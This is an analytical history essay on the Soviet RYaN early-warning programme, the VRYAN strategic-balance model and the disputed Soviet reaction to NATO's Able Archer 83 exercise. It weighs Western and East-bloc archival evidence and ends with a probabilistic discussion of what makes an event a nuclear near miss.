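The name RYaN comes from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. The National Security Archive (2018) published two speeches in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, set out the idea behind it. On 25 March 1981 he told KGB officers that their foreign service was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy", including preparations for a nuclear strike. He repeated the instruction in May with Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, in the audience.

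Miles connects this worry with Germany's surprise attack on the Soviet Union in June 1941, which the commanders of the 1980s had lived through. But he adds that in 1941 the Soviet Union failed to react to the intelligence it had, so collecting more warnings would not have solved the problem.

In May 1982 the heads of the Soviet-bloc intelligence services agreed on recommendations for early warning. The KGB sent instructions to some of its posts abroad in February 1983, with seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers were to find out where Western leaders would go in a war, inspect civil defence shelters, check the stocks of blood banks and watch church leaders. They also had to monitor the institutions that would run a nuclear war, and report on them at least every two weeks. The KGB warned them that NATO would probably prepare its attack under cover of manoeuvres or training.

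The KGB wanted this information to lengthen the "period of anticipation" that the Soviet Union needed "to take retaliatory measures". The National Security Archive takes this to mean a pre-emptive strike, which is possible, but the instruction refers to retaliation, and under Podvig's account even retaliation needed preparation time. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told his East German counterpart Markus Wolf in October 1983 that the aim was to deny the adversary "the option of a surprise".

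By late 1984 the services had a longer catalogue, and Miles sorts its signs into four classes:

- **Politico-military:** unusually full car parks at government offices, former presidents arriving in Washington, officials abruptly leaving dinners and balls, extra maintenance on nuclear missiles, and troops receiving protective suits.
- **Intelligence:** more Western agents entering the Soviet bloc, tighter travel limits on its diplomats, and embassies destroying documents in bulk.
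- **Civil defence:** blood drives, spot checks on fallout shelters, and museums closing so that staff could move the exhibits.
- **Economic:** large transfers of money to banks in neutral countries, and the mass slaughter of livestock.

The National Security Archive considers many of the 1983 tasks very poor ways to detect an attack, but thinks that watching missile depots, communications and nuclear decision-makers might have given real warning. The poor signs have too many ordinary causes. For example, a car park may be full because of a budget deadline, and a blood drive may follow a train crash.

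The length of the list made this worse. The final version, completed in 1986, had 292 indicators. If each independently had only a 1 percent chance of appearing in an ordinary week, about three would appear in an average week. At least one would appear in 95 percent of weeks, so an officer who looked hard would nearly always have something to report.

### The rule on reporting

Much of what the West knows about how RYaN worked day to day comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. Miles cites Gordievsky's statement that posts abroad had to report alarming information even when their officers doubted it.

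There is a case for such a rule, because an officer in London sees only some of the evidence and headquarters may be able to put scattered clues together, as nobody did before Pearl Harbor. But the rule works only if officers report their doubts along with the facts and headquarters takes those doubts seriously. If the doubts are left out, analysts in Moscow will think that officers in London believed what they had reported only as a rumour.

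The PFIAB report described the result as a "self-reinforcing cycle". Leaders worried about an attack and told intelligence officers to look for signs of one. The officers found some, because they had been told what to look for and the signs were common. Leaders in Moscow could then take the growing number of reports as proof that the danger was increasing and ask for still more. The number of reports depended partly on how hard the officers were looking, so it could rise without any change in what the Americans were doing. Several posts might also repeat the same rumour, which would then look like separate confirmation.

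American counter-intelligence may have made matters worse. The FBI told PFIAB that US agencies running double agents had sometimes given the Soviets material about military programmes that could suggest the United States intended to strike first. A KGB officer could have passed on such material without exaggerating it.

The evidence is better for the rule than for the whole cycle. The February instructions survive, and Kryuchkov confirmed to Wolf that some officers abroad were reporting every two weeks. But nobody has published a Soviet document showing that these reports made a particular leader more afraid. A 1988 American intelligence estimate, which PFIAB quotes, traced the programme to concern among political leaders, so at least some of the fear came before the reports.

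### The computer model

The PFIAB report also describes a KGB computer model called VRYAN, whose name adds the Russian word for "surprise" to RYaN. According to the report, the KGB developed the model in the 1970s after deciding that the balance between the superpowers had become too complicated to judge without one. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, so they tried to measure how far behind the Soviet Union was.

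Military and economic specialists built a database of 40,000 weighted elements. They reportedly chose the military, political and economic factors they thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, labour, natural resources and currency reserves. The program then compared Soviet power with American power, which the analysts set at 100.

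The experts thought that the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at a score of 60 and would have a comfortable margin at 70. The critical threshold was 40, below which the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45. According to a partly censored passage, the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. Because of the censorship, readers cannot tell who made this claim or how he knew.

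A score of this kind does not measure whether anyone in Washington wants a war. The analysts assumed that superiority leads to attack, and the calculation could not test that assumption. Because the score was relative, a bad year for the Soviet economy could move it closer to the danger line even if the United States did nothing new.

PFIAB thought such a model might have appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. But it said it did not know how much the model influenced the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. It found no evidence that the Politburo had based any contingency plans on the results, and the model apparently had no connection to military operational plans. American knowledge of the model was second-hand, and at one point CIA analysts would say only that its existence was "likely".

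The model estimated how tempting an attack would be for the United States, which might change over years, whereas the indicators were signs that an attack was being prepared and might change within days. In Bayesian terms, the model's score worked somewhat like a base rate and the indicators like new evidence. PFIAB's summary lists the model and the indicators as separate measures, though it uses the name VRYAN for both. The National Security Archive reads the report as saying that agents' indicators also went into the model's database. This is plausible, but PFIAB wrote that it had not seen the individual data elements.

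### How far RYaN had got by 1983

Miles uses East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet papers to argue that RYaN was still a research project in autumn 1983. An East German defence ministry paper from February 1983 called it a "multi-year, complex scientific investigation" into using computers for intelligence analysis. The KGB had placed it in a research institute rather than an operational directorate. Until early 1985, officials usually called it a "problem" to solve rather than an operation. In October 1983, about a month before Able Archer, Kryuchkov told the East Germans that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken".

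The intelligence services were still arguing about which signs to count. Erich Mielke, the East German security minister, complained in 1983 that the list was too narrow, and the 292 indicators were not final until 1986. That year, intelligence officials still thought the technology needed significant improvement before policymakers could rely on it. The KGB ended the project in late 1991, and according to Miles it had produced no results.

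Many people in the Soviet bloc also distrusted RYaN. Wolf later called it a "burdensome waste of time". In a 1984 note, he worried about false signs and wanted constant checks on whether events amounted to a real crisis. His service pointed out that earlier Soviet attempts to use computers in intelligence had often failed. In 1985 Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official in Moscow, observed that American computers had reported flocks of geese and forest fires as Soviet attacks, and he saw no reason to trust Soviet computers more. Gordievsky himself said that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the system seriously.

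This evidence makes it hard to believe that a RYaN computer's output could have led the Politburo to attack in November 1983, and the score of 45 dates from 1984. The evidence is also hard to reconcile with PFIAB's description of a model that had been running for years and produced monthly reports for the Politburo. The KGB may have had an older model of the strategic balance while developing a more ambitious one that would also process indicators, or PFIAB's informants may have exaggerated what existed.

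But Miles's evidence mostly concerns the analytical system. The February instructions and the fortnightly reports show that officers were already collecting indicators before anyone had agreed how to weigh the results. A half-finished programme might even have been more misleading than a finished one, since alarming reports could reach Moscow without any agreed method for discounting them. The doubts that Miles documents would have reduced this danger only if the people reading the reports shared those doubts. Wolf and Gordievsky were sceptical, but there is less evidence about the views of Andropov, who had started the programme and was leading the country by 1983.

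### The decisions nobody had to make

According to the published record, officers and officials resolved the alarms of 1962, 1979, 1980 and 1983 before any president or General Secretary had to decide whether to launch. These cases are good evidence that warning systems fail in ways their designers did not expect, and that trained people can catch the failures within minutes when they have time and another source to check. They do not show what Carter would have done if Brzezinski had reached him, or what Andropov would have done if the General Staff had believed the satellite warning.

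Most of the alarms also came when nobody expected an attack that day. The exception was the 1962 alarm, which came as the Cuban Missile Crisis was ending. In September 1983 the two sides' forces were not confronting each other as they had over Cuba. Podvig thinks a false alarm during a crisis would be significantly more dangerous. If American bombers had already been dispersing, Petrov's superiors might have been slower to accept his judgement that the alarm was false, because a report of five missiles would have matched an attack they already half expected.

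Andropov, who would have led the Soviet side, was very sick and had not appeared in public since 18 August. According to PFIAB, no more than three political leaders could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and in an extreme emergency the General Secretary might have to do it alone. In public articles, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, seemed to doubt that the ageing leadership could meet its responsibilities in a crisis. Andropov did understand that warning systems could fail, at least American ones. In January 1983 he told Hans-Jochen Vogel, a West German politician, that the Americans had fired rockets at flocks of geese, and that war could follow if such rockets landed on Soviet territory.

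The Soviet procedure required waiting for explosions, which gave good protection against a false alarm from a satellite but none against a false belief that NATO had already decided to attack. General Valentin Varennikov of the General Staff recalled that the 1983 Soviet exercise Zapad 83 rehearsed a pre-emptive strike in response to "reliable data" that the enemy's leaders had decided to attack. He does not explain what would have made the data reliable in the passage that the National Security Archive quotes.

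## Conflicting archives on the Soviet reaction to Able Archer

If anyone in Moscow concluded in 1983 that NATO had decided to attack, it was most likely during Able Archer. The argument over whether anyone did often mixes three claims. Hardly anyone now disputes that Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on an unusual alert in early November. It is much less certain that the KGB or the General Staff thought the exercise might hide an attack. There is no direct evidence that Soviet leaders came close to striking first. Even the National Security Archive, which believes the scare was real, accepts that there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch.

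Miles points out that historians who have used East-bloc archives mostly doubt that there was a Soviet war scare, while those who believe there was one rely on Western files and one defector, Oleg Gordievsky.

### The Korean airliner

Soviet forces did misread one event that autumn, and the evidence for it is much better than any for Able Archer. When they shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 on 1 September, their ground controllers believed they were following an American spy plane. The US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, found "no question" about the controllers' belief in an internal history quoted by the National Security Archive. An American reconnaissance aircraft had been nearby on a parallel route, waiting to observe a Soviet missile test. The American account agrees with what Kryuchkov told Mielke in private later that month.

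The controllers took the airliner for the military intruder they had reason to expect. That spring, US Navy aircraft had flown a mock bombing run over a Soviet military site on Zeleny, a small island in the Kuril chain, and Andropov had responded with a "shoot to kill" order against any further intruders.

Reagan's officials then insisted that Soviet forces could not have confused a Boeing 747 with a 707. According to the agency's history, they were wrong. Andropov publicly accused the American secret services of arranging the flight as a "sophisticated provocation".

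Nobody has released an intercept or a private remark of this quality about Able Archer. Historians have to infer what Soviet commanders believed from what their forces did and what people said years later.

### Gordievsky's telegram

Gordievsky told his British handlers about the mood in Moscow while working at the KGB's London post. The public first heard of it in 1988, when the journalist Gordon Brook-Shepherd wrote that the Kremlin had pressed "what came close to a panic button" over Able Archer. Two years later, in a book with the historian Christopher Andrew, Gordievsky described an urgent telegram from KGB headquarters that reported an alert at American bases. It had arrived on 8 or 9 November 1983; he could not remember which. He took the telegram to mean that Moscow feared the exercise "marked the beginning of preparations for a nuclear first strike".

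Gordievsky smuggled out other KGB papers, and documents from several archives have since supported his account of RYaN, but nobody has found this telegram. Miles adds that KGB officers who were then in the Washington embassy do not recall seeing it. Both facts are weak evidence against the telegram, because the KGB's own files are closed and a message from Moscow to the KGB's London post would not necessarily have reached East Berlin or Prague.

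Even a genuine telegram might mean less than Gordievsky thought. The historian Mark Kramer suggests that KGB officers picked up unfounded rumours about the exercise and reported them, as their rules required, and that Gordievsky misinterpreted the result. Miles finds this convincing, and it is a reasonable guess, but Kramer has no copy of the telegram either. At most, such a message would show that someone at headquarters thought an attack possible enough to warn officers abroad, not that Andropov or the General Staff agreed.

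Gordievsky was less alarmed than many of the writers who cite him. He told his debriefers in 1985 that he had never believed in the threat, and that the London post had ignored the demand for warning signs until it realised that Moscow was serious. He suspected that the campaign might be an internal political manoeuvre. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, first deputy chief of the General Staff in 1983, dismissed his story as "self-serving falsifications" and said that the staff would probably not have told a KGB officer its secrets. If that is true, Gordievsky was a poor witness to the General Staff's intentions, and we cannot infer them from what he didn't know.

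### The alert in East Germany and Poland

American intelligence reports on Soviet military activity provide stronger evidence. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who headed intelligence for the US Air Forces in Europe in 1983, described two of these reports in a letter of January 1989, shortly before he retired as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The State Department published the letter in its *Editorial Note* (2021), an appendix to its official documentary history.

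According to the letter, the fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert on the evening of 2 November, and their command posts worked around the clock. Each regiment had orders to arm one squadron and keep it at 30 minutes' readiness to "destroy first-line enemy targets". Perroots calculated that this meant at least 108 aircraft if the order applied equally everywhere. A squadron at Neuruppin asked to leave off its radar-jamming equipment because of an unexpected problem with weight and balance. Perroots's analysts inferred that the crews were loading a combination of weapons they had never loaded before, which suggested that the weapons were real and meant for war.

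Perroots saw the first report on 5 November. He told his commander, General Billy Minter, that the activity was probably a reaction to Able Archer, and that there was too little evidence to justify raising the American alert. The second report is dated 2 December, three weeks after the exercise. According to it, the head of the Soviet Air Forces, Marshal Kutakhov, had ordered the alert, which covered every unit of the Soviet 4th Air Army and included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Soviet units had also secretly stopped flying. The Americans missed this at first because a weekend and the holiday of 7 November could explain the lack of flights.

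The National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021) opened its summary with the phrase about nuclear weapons when the letter came out. The phrase is good evidence that a very senior officer had ordered a nuclear alert, but it does not show why. An air force might make the same preparations out of fear of an attack, to rehearse its response to one, or to show NATO that it was ready. Perroots himself was unsure how close war had come, or whether it had been possible at all.

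The dates offer a little evidence about what caused the Soviet alert. Nate Jones of the National Security Archive and Gordon Barrass, a former member of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, argued over them in letters reprinted in Unredacted's *able archer 83 less frightening than many have claimed* (2017). Jones cites a US Air Force report showing that the exercise began on 7 November. Barrass says the Soviet General Staff had chosen 2 November as the day for some forces to go on higher alert. If both are right, the alert started five days before the exercise, so nothing the Soviets overheard during the exercise can have caused it.

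An early start fits a planned precaution or a counter-exercise better than sudden panic. But the KGB had warned its officers in February that NATO might attack under cover of manoeuvres, and a commander who took this seriously would also have wanted his aircraft ready before the manoeuvres began. The State Department's historians write that the Soviet military "unquestionably" reacted differently to Able Archer than to earlier NATO exercises, but that the reason "remains unclear".

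### The PFIAB report and its hedges

Perroots's letter prompted PFIAB to investigate. Its staff read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews, all with American and British officials. The report is therefore much more authoritative on what Western intelligence detected than on what anyone in Moscow thought.

The PFIAB report describes a Soviet reaction "unparalleled in scale". According to the National Security Archive's summary, the Soviets flew more than 36 intelligence missions over northern seas, probably to see whether American naval forces were moving forward. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Flights other than intelligence missions stopped from 4 to 10 November. PFIAB thought this was probably to keep as many aircraft as possible available for combat.

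PFIAB explained these actions cautiously. It wrote that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" that the exercise was cover for an attack, and that the depth of their concern was "difficult to gauge". It also wrote that it "appears" that "at least some Soviet forces" were preparing "to preempt or counterattack". The distinction matters because NATO's own forces prepared to counterattack every day, whereas a force that prepares to pre-empt may start the war. Elsewhere in the report PFIAB was firmer, writing that there is "little doubt in our minds" that Able Archer genuinely worried the Soviets, so quoting either passage alone can mislead readers about the whole report.

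The report also argues that the 1983 exercise had unusual features. NATO sent messages that moved its forces, on paper, through every stage of alert. American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Other documents describe a move from permanent to alternate war headquarters, new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and "slips of the tongue" in which people referred to B-52 flights as nuclear "strikes". Jones argues that Able Archer was more than a headquarters exercise because soldiers practised nuclear-release procedures in the field near Ulm, Heilbronn and Schwäbisch Gmünd.

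Barrass replies that neither PFIAB nor the soldier Jones quotes gave dates for these drills, and that similar training went on throughout the year. He also points out that the missiles near Ulm must have been Pershing 1As. With a maximum range of about 740 kilometres, they could not reach the Soviet Union from West Germany. He believes that Soviet planners expected a surprise attack to begin with Pershing IIs, which became operational only in December.

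His objections seriously weaken the claim that NATO troops were behaving provocatively during Able Archer itself. The point about the Pershings is also a good reason for Soviet staff officers to have stayed calm, but it does not show that every air commander in East Germany reached the conclusion a well-informed planner should have.

British intelligence was alarmed at the time. By March 1984 the Joint Intelligence Committee had reviewed the episode, and a British defence paper refers to "an unprecedented Soviet reaction". Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, asked her ministers how to remove the danger that Moscow would overreact after misjudging Western intentions. She also wanted the committee to consider how to raise the matter with the Americans. But Barrass, who studied these assessments as a member of the committee, says they reflected Gordievsky's reports and intercepted communications.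 PFIAB drew on the same kinds of evidence, so the two governments' papers are not fully independent confirmations.

### What Soviet officers remembered

Some Soviet testimony suggests that the alert extended beyond the air force. General Viktor Yesin, who worked on SS-20 medium-range missiles at Strategic Rocket Forces headquarters, recalled that his and other nuclear forces went on "combat alert" and received news of the exercise every six or eight hours. He was fairly sure that Marshal Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, was in the protected central command post at the height of the exercise.

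Both camps quote Yesin. Miles cites his statement that Soviet commanders knew NATO was holding an exercise and not planning a nuclear strike. In the National Security Archive's version of his interview, he adds that "we couldn't fully eliminate the chance" of a strike. Together, the two statements describe officers who thought an attack unlikely and took precautions anyway, as officers responsible for nuclear weapons ordinarily do.

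Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, wrote in the party newspaper *Pravda* on 19 November that NATO's exercises were "increasingly difficult to distinguish" from a real deployment for aggression. The General Staff's confidential journal *Military Thought* repeated the warning in February 1984. Ustinov's article was propaganda published during a campaign against the new missiles, so it is poor evidence of private fear. The journal is a slightly better source because it was meant for officers, but its author quoted Ustinov and attributed a similar judgement to "Western military observers". Ustinov was also writing about Autumn Forge, which had 300,000 participants, and did not single out the nuclear exercise at the end of it.

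This confusion of names affects the interviews too. In 1990 Akhromeyev told the journalist Don Oberdorfer that he did not remember Able Archer, but that Autumn Forge and Reforger had been NATO's most dangerous exercises. Soviet officials asked only about "Able Archer" could therefore easily have given a misleading answer.

Most senior witnesses deny that they expected an attack. Andrian Danilevich, the General Staff's chief adviser on nuclear doctrine, vividly remembered frightening situations in 1983 but said that the staff never felt an immediate threat. He thought the KGB exaggerated because it was incompetent in military affairs. Gelii Batenin, who worked for Akhromeyev, recalled the tensest period since 1962 but no fear of imminent war. Georgii Kornienko, the first deputy foreign minister, said twice that Able Archer had never come to his attention. Vitalii Kataev, an adviser in the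 Central Committee's defence department, was the most worried of these witnesses. He called the early 1980s "a pre-wartime period" and remembered officials organising night shifts so that someone was always on duty.

Akhromeyev, Danilevich and Batenin readily described the period as dangerous, so a retired officer's reluctance to admit that an exercise frightened him does not fully explain their accounts. All three distinguished general tension from the expectation of an attack in the coming days. Kornienko's denial calls for more caution. Sergei Tarasenko, another Foreign Ministry official, said that Kornienko once showed him a KGB paper reporting that the United States had prepared for a first strike and might aim it at Soviet command centres. As Tarasenko described it, the paper did not mention Able Archer, but it suggests that fear of an attack had spread beyond the KGB.

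### The estimates of 1984

In their first full assessment, SNIE 11-10-84/JX of May 1984, the US intelligence agencies wrote that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict or confrontation" with the United States, and that Soviet talk of war was mainly propaganda to discredit American policy. They described the reaction to Able Archer as an elaborate counter-exercise, "somewhat greater than usual". Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the May estimate, later summarized its conclusion as the Soviets "just rattling their pots and pans". The agencies reached the same conclusion in a second estimate that August.

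The analysts' one specific argument about the exercise was that Moscow, by raising the readiness of selected air units only, had "clearly revealed" that it did not think an attack possible. This kind of inference is sensible, because a government that expects a nuclear strike should protect its missiles, submarines and leaders as well as its fighter-bombers.

The premise looks weaker now. Yesin says that missile forces went on alert. Miles, who agrees with the estimate's conclusion, reports that some intercontinental missile bases also raised their readiness and practised launches. He adds that these bases stayed well below the level required for war, that there was no general alert, and that crews were told to attribute the higher risk to the 7 November holiday. Soviet officers thought they might be vulnerable during both holidays and exercises. So the readiness was wider than the analysts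 believed, but still much narrower than one would expect from leaders who thought a nuclear attack was coming.

PFIAB mainly criticized the May estimate for overconfidence. The estimate acknowledged that analysts could not yet examine in detail how Moscow had assessed recent NATO exercises, but it stated its conclusion firmly anyway. It did not specify what defensive steps the analysts would have expected to see if Soviet fear were real. PFIAB also thought the analysts had explained away inconvenient facts one at a time by finding a separate military or political purpose for each Soviet action, a habit Jervis had warned about. PFIAB conceded that some of its criticism relied on information that arrived after 1984.

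When Perroots complained again in 1989, CIA officials answered that his letter contained no new data that would change the strategic judgement. They noted that a 1988 estimate had already accepted that at least some Soviet leaders thought a surprise attack was possible even without a crisis. This differed considerably from the wording of May 1984. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which Perroots had led, still attributed the Soviet measures mainly to instability in the leadership as Andropov rose to power.

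### East-bloc reports and a spy at NATO

Warsaw Pact intelligence services knew a great deal about NATO's exercises. In September 1983 the East German defence minister, Heinz Hoffmann, told the country's leader, Erich Honecker, that the autumn manoeuvres would be much like those of earlier years, but with 250,000 troops instead of 410,000. An East German military report described the script in advance, including the chemical attack and NATO's limited use of nuclear weapons. It explained that the nuclear escalation was "a function of the exercise's objectives" and did not reflect how NATO saw the international situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence covered Able Archer in little more than a page and described it as a rehearsal of consultation and command.

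Miles treats these papers as evidence of calm across the bloc. They make it hard to argue that the nuclear scenario itself shocked anyone, but they have limits that he mentions only in his notes. The East German report has a related exercise, Wintex/Cimex 83, in its title, although he says that it covers both exercises and that analysts regularly treated the two together. The Czechoslovak report dates from 1984, when everyone knew that NATO had not attacked, so a short, untroubled summary would be expected even if its writers had been alarmed in November.

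Knowing the script is also only partly reassuring, because a government that wanted to attack under cover of an exercise would publish a normal scenario and follow it until the last moment. An analyst who feared this would need other evidence, such as the absence of real mobilisation or information from inside NATO. Batenin said that Soviet listeners monitored NATO's nuclear-release communications every hour and believed that they would recognise a genuine order. If they were right, this monitoring was a better safeguard than a copy of the scenario.

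East Germany also had a spy, Rainer Rupp, at NATO headquarters in Brussels. According to later accounts that Miles cites, Rupp reported that there was no sign NATO was preparing for war. He has since given differing accounts of Moscow's state of mind. Jones quotes him as saying that he was told "the Russians are really scared", and in 2015 that they were "completely convinced" the exercise was cover for a real strike. Barrass advises treating this with considerable scepticism. Rupp was well placed to know what NATO was doing, so his reassurance is credible. But he had no direct view of the Kremlin, and because he has a reputation for having calmed the Soviets, he has some reason to say they were frightened.

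### The silence of the Politburo

The Politburo met on 15 November, for the first time since the exercise, and discussed domestic matters such as choosing members of the Supreme Soviet, the country's parliament. On 24 November it discussed the economy. The ministers also decided not to shoot down another foreign aircraft if it strayed into Soviet airspace. The available minutes contain nothing about Able Archer or a surprise attack. Miles concludes that top policymakers "paid it no heed".

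The National Security Archive replies that the important conversations took place at Andropov's hospital bed, from which he was running the country and to which he summoned advisers, generals and Politburo members. Miles answers that Andropov's security staff remembered no emergency visits of this kind, and that the Politburo had held an emergency meeting without him on 2 September, the day after the Korean airliner was shot down.

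The comparison with September is fair, but the two events called for different kinds of decision. The loss of the airliner set off a public diplomatic crisis that the whole leadership had to handle. A temporary alert of aircraft and missiles might have needed approval from only the defence minister and the General Staff. By 15 November the exercise had been over for four days, so the leadership had nothing left to decide about it.

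The lack of any mention in the minutes is therefore strong evidence against the claim that Soviet leaders considered starting a nuclear war, but weak evidence against the claim that the military took precautions. Soviet doctrine required the Politburo's involvement in a pre-emptive strike, and leaders who had just considered one would probably have left some trace in the records or in one another's memoirs. Officers who had quietly taken precautions for a week might have left no trace in either.

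### When the alert ended

An ingenious argument against a Soviet war scare is based on timing. In NATO's script, permission to use nuclear weapons came on 9 November, and Miles says the Warsaw Pact ended its alert the same day. Leaders who feared that the exercise concealed an attack would hardly have relaxed just when the attack was most likely to come.

The date the alert ended is not certain enough to support the argument. PFIAB reported that normal flying did not resume until after 10 November. Perroots recalled that satellite or aerial photographs showed fully armed fighters on alert at an East German base at about 9 November. The title of the American report of 2 December gave the dates 2–11 November, though these may refer to the exercise rather than the alert. Yesin, whom Miles cites among his sources for the end of the alert, remembered the missile forces being at heightened readiness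 during the climax of the exercise. Different units may have stood down on different days.

But if the alert did end on 9 November, the timing would be strong evidence against the idea that fear rose steadily until the last day. It would be much weaker evidence of what Soviet officers had believed on 2 November, when they armed the aircraft. Commanders might have stopped because Rupp or the radio monitors had reassured them, or they might never have been afraid and stopped because their own counter-exercise was complete.

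Most of this evidence fits the view that Soviet commanders knew NATO was holding its usual exercise and thought an attack improbable, but took more precautions than in earlier years because of the new missiles, the state of relations with the West and their own doctrine about surprise attack. Barrass holds a similar view. He accepts that many Soviet people were scared, but believes that Andropov, Ustinov, the General Staff and military intelligence did not expect a first strike. Even so, there may have been danger at lower levels, in units that had armed their aircraft without knowing what their superiors knew. Historians have very little evidence from those units.

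### Misreading Soviet fear

American officials could overestimate or underestimate how frightened the Soviets were. The analysts of 1984 knew that NATO had no plan to attack, which made it easy to assume that Moscow knew it too. PFIAB called this assumption an "especially grave error". Politics may have contributed to the error. Some Americans suspected that Britain was using the episode to make Reagan soften his language and delay the new missiles. The State Department wanted a version of the May estimate to show NATO allies, and the resulting text left out Able Archer.

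PFIAB may have made the opposite error. By 1990 it had Gordievsky's full account of KGB fears and could interpret the 1983 air alert as another sign of them. Yet Perroots stressed that Gordievsky had known nothing about the alert. The two pieces of evidence are therefore independent, which gives them more weight together, but it also means that no witness connects them and that PFIAB inferred the connection itself. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, largely agrees with Miles and uses this history to warn about judging what another country's leaders thought from American archives, since even high-level reports with access to every secret file can be wrong about that.

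Torigian also doubts how much a calm reaction would prove. Able Archer took place every year, so it was a weak test of how Soviet leaders would behave under a real shock. He thinks the September satellite alarm was arguably a better test.

Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, recalled in 1988 that when the president heard reports of Soviet fear, he thought the Soviets were either paranoid in ways that America could not let itself worry about or pretending in order to intimidate. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2021) cited this recollection against those who saw Perroots's letter as proof of a scare. But because McFarlane was describing Reagan's beliefs, his recollection is good evidence that the White House was sceptical, but it is of almost no help in judging whether that scepticism was justified.

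In January 1984, Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, wrote that the Soviet leadership was not overly nervous about an immediate armed confrontation, but was very nervous about a decisive shift in military power over the next five to ten years. This fits what Ustinov told his Warsaw Pact colleagues in October 1983, when he described the Pershing and cruise missiles due in Europe as a means for a "decapitation strike", an attack intended to kill a country's leaders before they can respond. The Soviet fear could have been sincere even though it concerned weapons that NATO had not yet deployed.

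### The closed records

Russian military files would help most to settle the argument. Kutakhov's order, and the General Staff papers behind it, might show whether the air force was rehearsing, showing its readiness or guarding against an attack that somebody thought possible. Reports from the regiments might show what pilots and their commanders believed they were preparing for. Military intelligence assessments from the first half of November would show whether the General Staff's analysts shared the KGB's suspicions.

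Someone with access to the KGB's outgoing telegrams for 8 and 9 November could quickly confirm or refute Gordievsky's story. Notes of Andropov's bedside meetings, if anyone took them, would test the National Security Archive's reply to Miles.

Western governments are also withholding papers. A British report, *The Detection of Soviet Preparations for War against NATO*, remains secret, and the published PFIAB report is missing most of its material from intercepts, including part of a passage on a possible "force-wide" alert. Jones thinks these papers may reveal a greater danger. Barrass, who studied the British assessments from the inside, doubts it. He argues that PFIAB would have reached stronger conclusions if it had known of something much worse.

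The US government has even withdrawn some evidence it had already published. The CIA refused to release the original of Perroots's letter, and an American appeals court upheld the refusal in 2024. The State Department then republished its history without the Able Archer documents. The National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* reports that 15 pages disappeared without explanation, and reproduces the missing records. Further Western releases could establish which Soviet units went on alert, with what weapons and for how long. But the explanation for the alert is probably still in Moscow, unless the intercepts recorded officers discussing their reasons.

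## What the two cases show about near misses

A near miss is an event that somebody says came close to nuclear use. The people who say this about 1962 include the leaders who managed the crisis, while the claim about 1983 comes mostly from a defector, American reviewers and later writers. The political scientist Andrew Bennett, in *Historical Case Study*, lists twelve occasions on which leaders are known to have contemplated using nuclear weapons, including Cuba but not Able Archer. Yet he also cites both as cases in which the danger was much greater than top leaders understood at the time. That is easy to defend for Cuba, where Washington did not know about the tactical warheads, but for Able Archer he assumes a level of danger that historians still dispute.

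| | Cuba, October 1962 | Able Archer, November 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong belief** | In Washington, that Moscow would not send missiles, and later that Cuba held no tactical warheads. In Moscow, that the secret would hold and Kennedy would accept the missiles once they were ready | In Moscow, possibly, that the exercise might hide an attack. In Washington, that Moscow knew it did not |
| **Who held it** | American analysts and most officials; Khrushchev | Perhaps some KGB and military officers; American analysts and officials |
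| **Did leaders know they were in a crisis?** | Yes, on both sides | Reagan did not, and no record shows that Andropov thought so |
| **Time available** | Thirteen days for Kennedy; minutes or hours for officers at sea and in the air | About a week or more of Soviet alert; half an hour at most after a reported launch from America |
| **Channels open** | Letters, the Soviet ambassador and public broadcasts, often with delays of hours | Embassies and the hotline, with no known message about the exercise |
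| **Who showed restraint** | Kennedy, after the loss of a U-2; Khrushchev, in accepting terms; perhaps officers on B-59 | American air commanders in Europe, who did not raise their own alert; perhaps the Soviet General Staff |
| **Quality of evidence** | Strong on Kennedy's decisions, thinner on Khrushchev's, weak on B-59 | Strong on the Soviet air alert, weak on the reason for it |

The two cases differ most in what the leaders knew about their own situation. Kennedy and Khrushchev knew they were in danger, so each could consider how his next step would look to the other. But the same awareness led them to put forces on alert, which brought nuclear-armed aircraft and submarines near each other. In 1983 far fewer forces were in contact, but if Soviet leaders had been badly frightened, nobody in Washington would have known to reassure them.

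### How close is close?

To call an event a near miss is to make a claim about what would have happened if something had gone differently. A nuclear war that starts from a misperception needs at least four steps. Someone in authority comes to believe, wrongly, that an attack is coming. He orders the use of nuclear weapons, his subordinates obey, and the weapons actually launch. The chance of the whole sequence is the product of the four chances, where each assumes that the earlier steps have already happened:

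chance of launch = chance of false belief × chance of an order × chance of obedience × chance of a successful launch

The following numbers are invented to show how the arithmetic works. An alarmed historian puts the four chances at 40, 20, 90 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 6.8 percent, or one in 15. A sceptical colleague puts them at 5, 2, 50 and 90 percent, which multiply to 0.045 percent, or about one in 2,200. Their estimates differ by at most a factor of ten on any single step, but their answers differ about 150-fold. For Able Archer, the surviving records would not require either of them to revise their estimates.

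The steps also tend to become more likely together, so treating them as unrelated makes a crisis look safer than it is. Suppose a leadership is equally likely to be calm or panicky, and nobody outside can tell which. If it is calm, the chance of a false belief is 2 percent, and the chance that an order follows is also 2 percent. If it is panicky, both are 50 percent. An analyst who averages each step separately gets 26 percent for each and multiplies them to reach about 7 percent. The correct figure is about 12.5 percent, because the leaders most likely to form the false belief are also the most likely to act on it.

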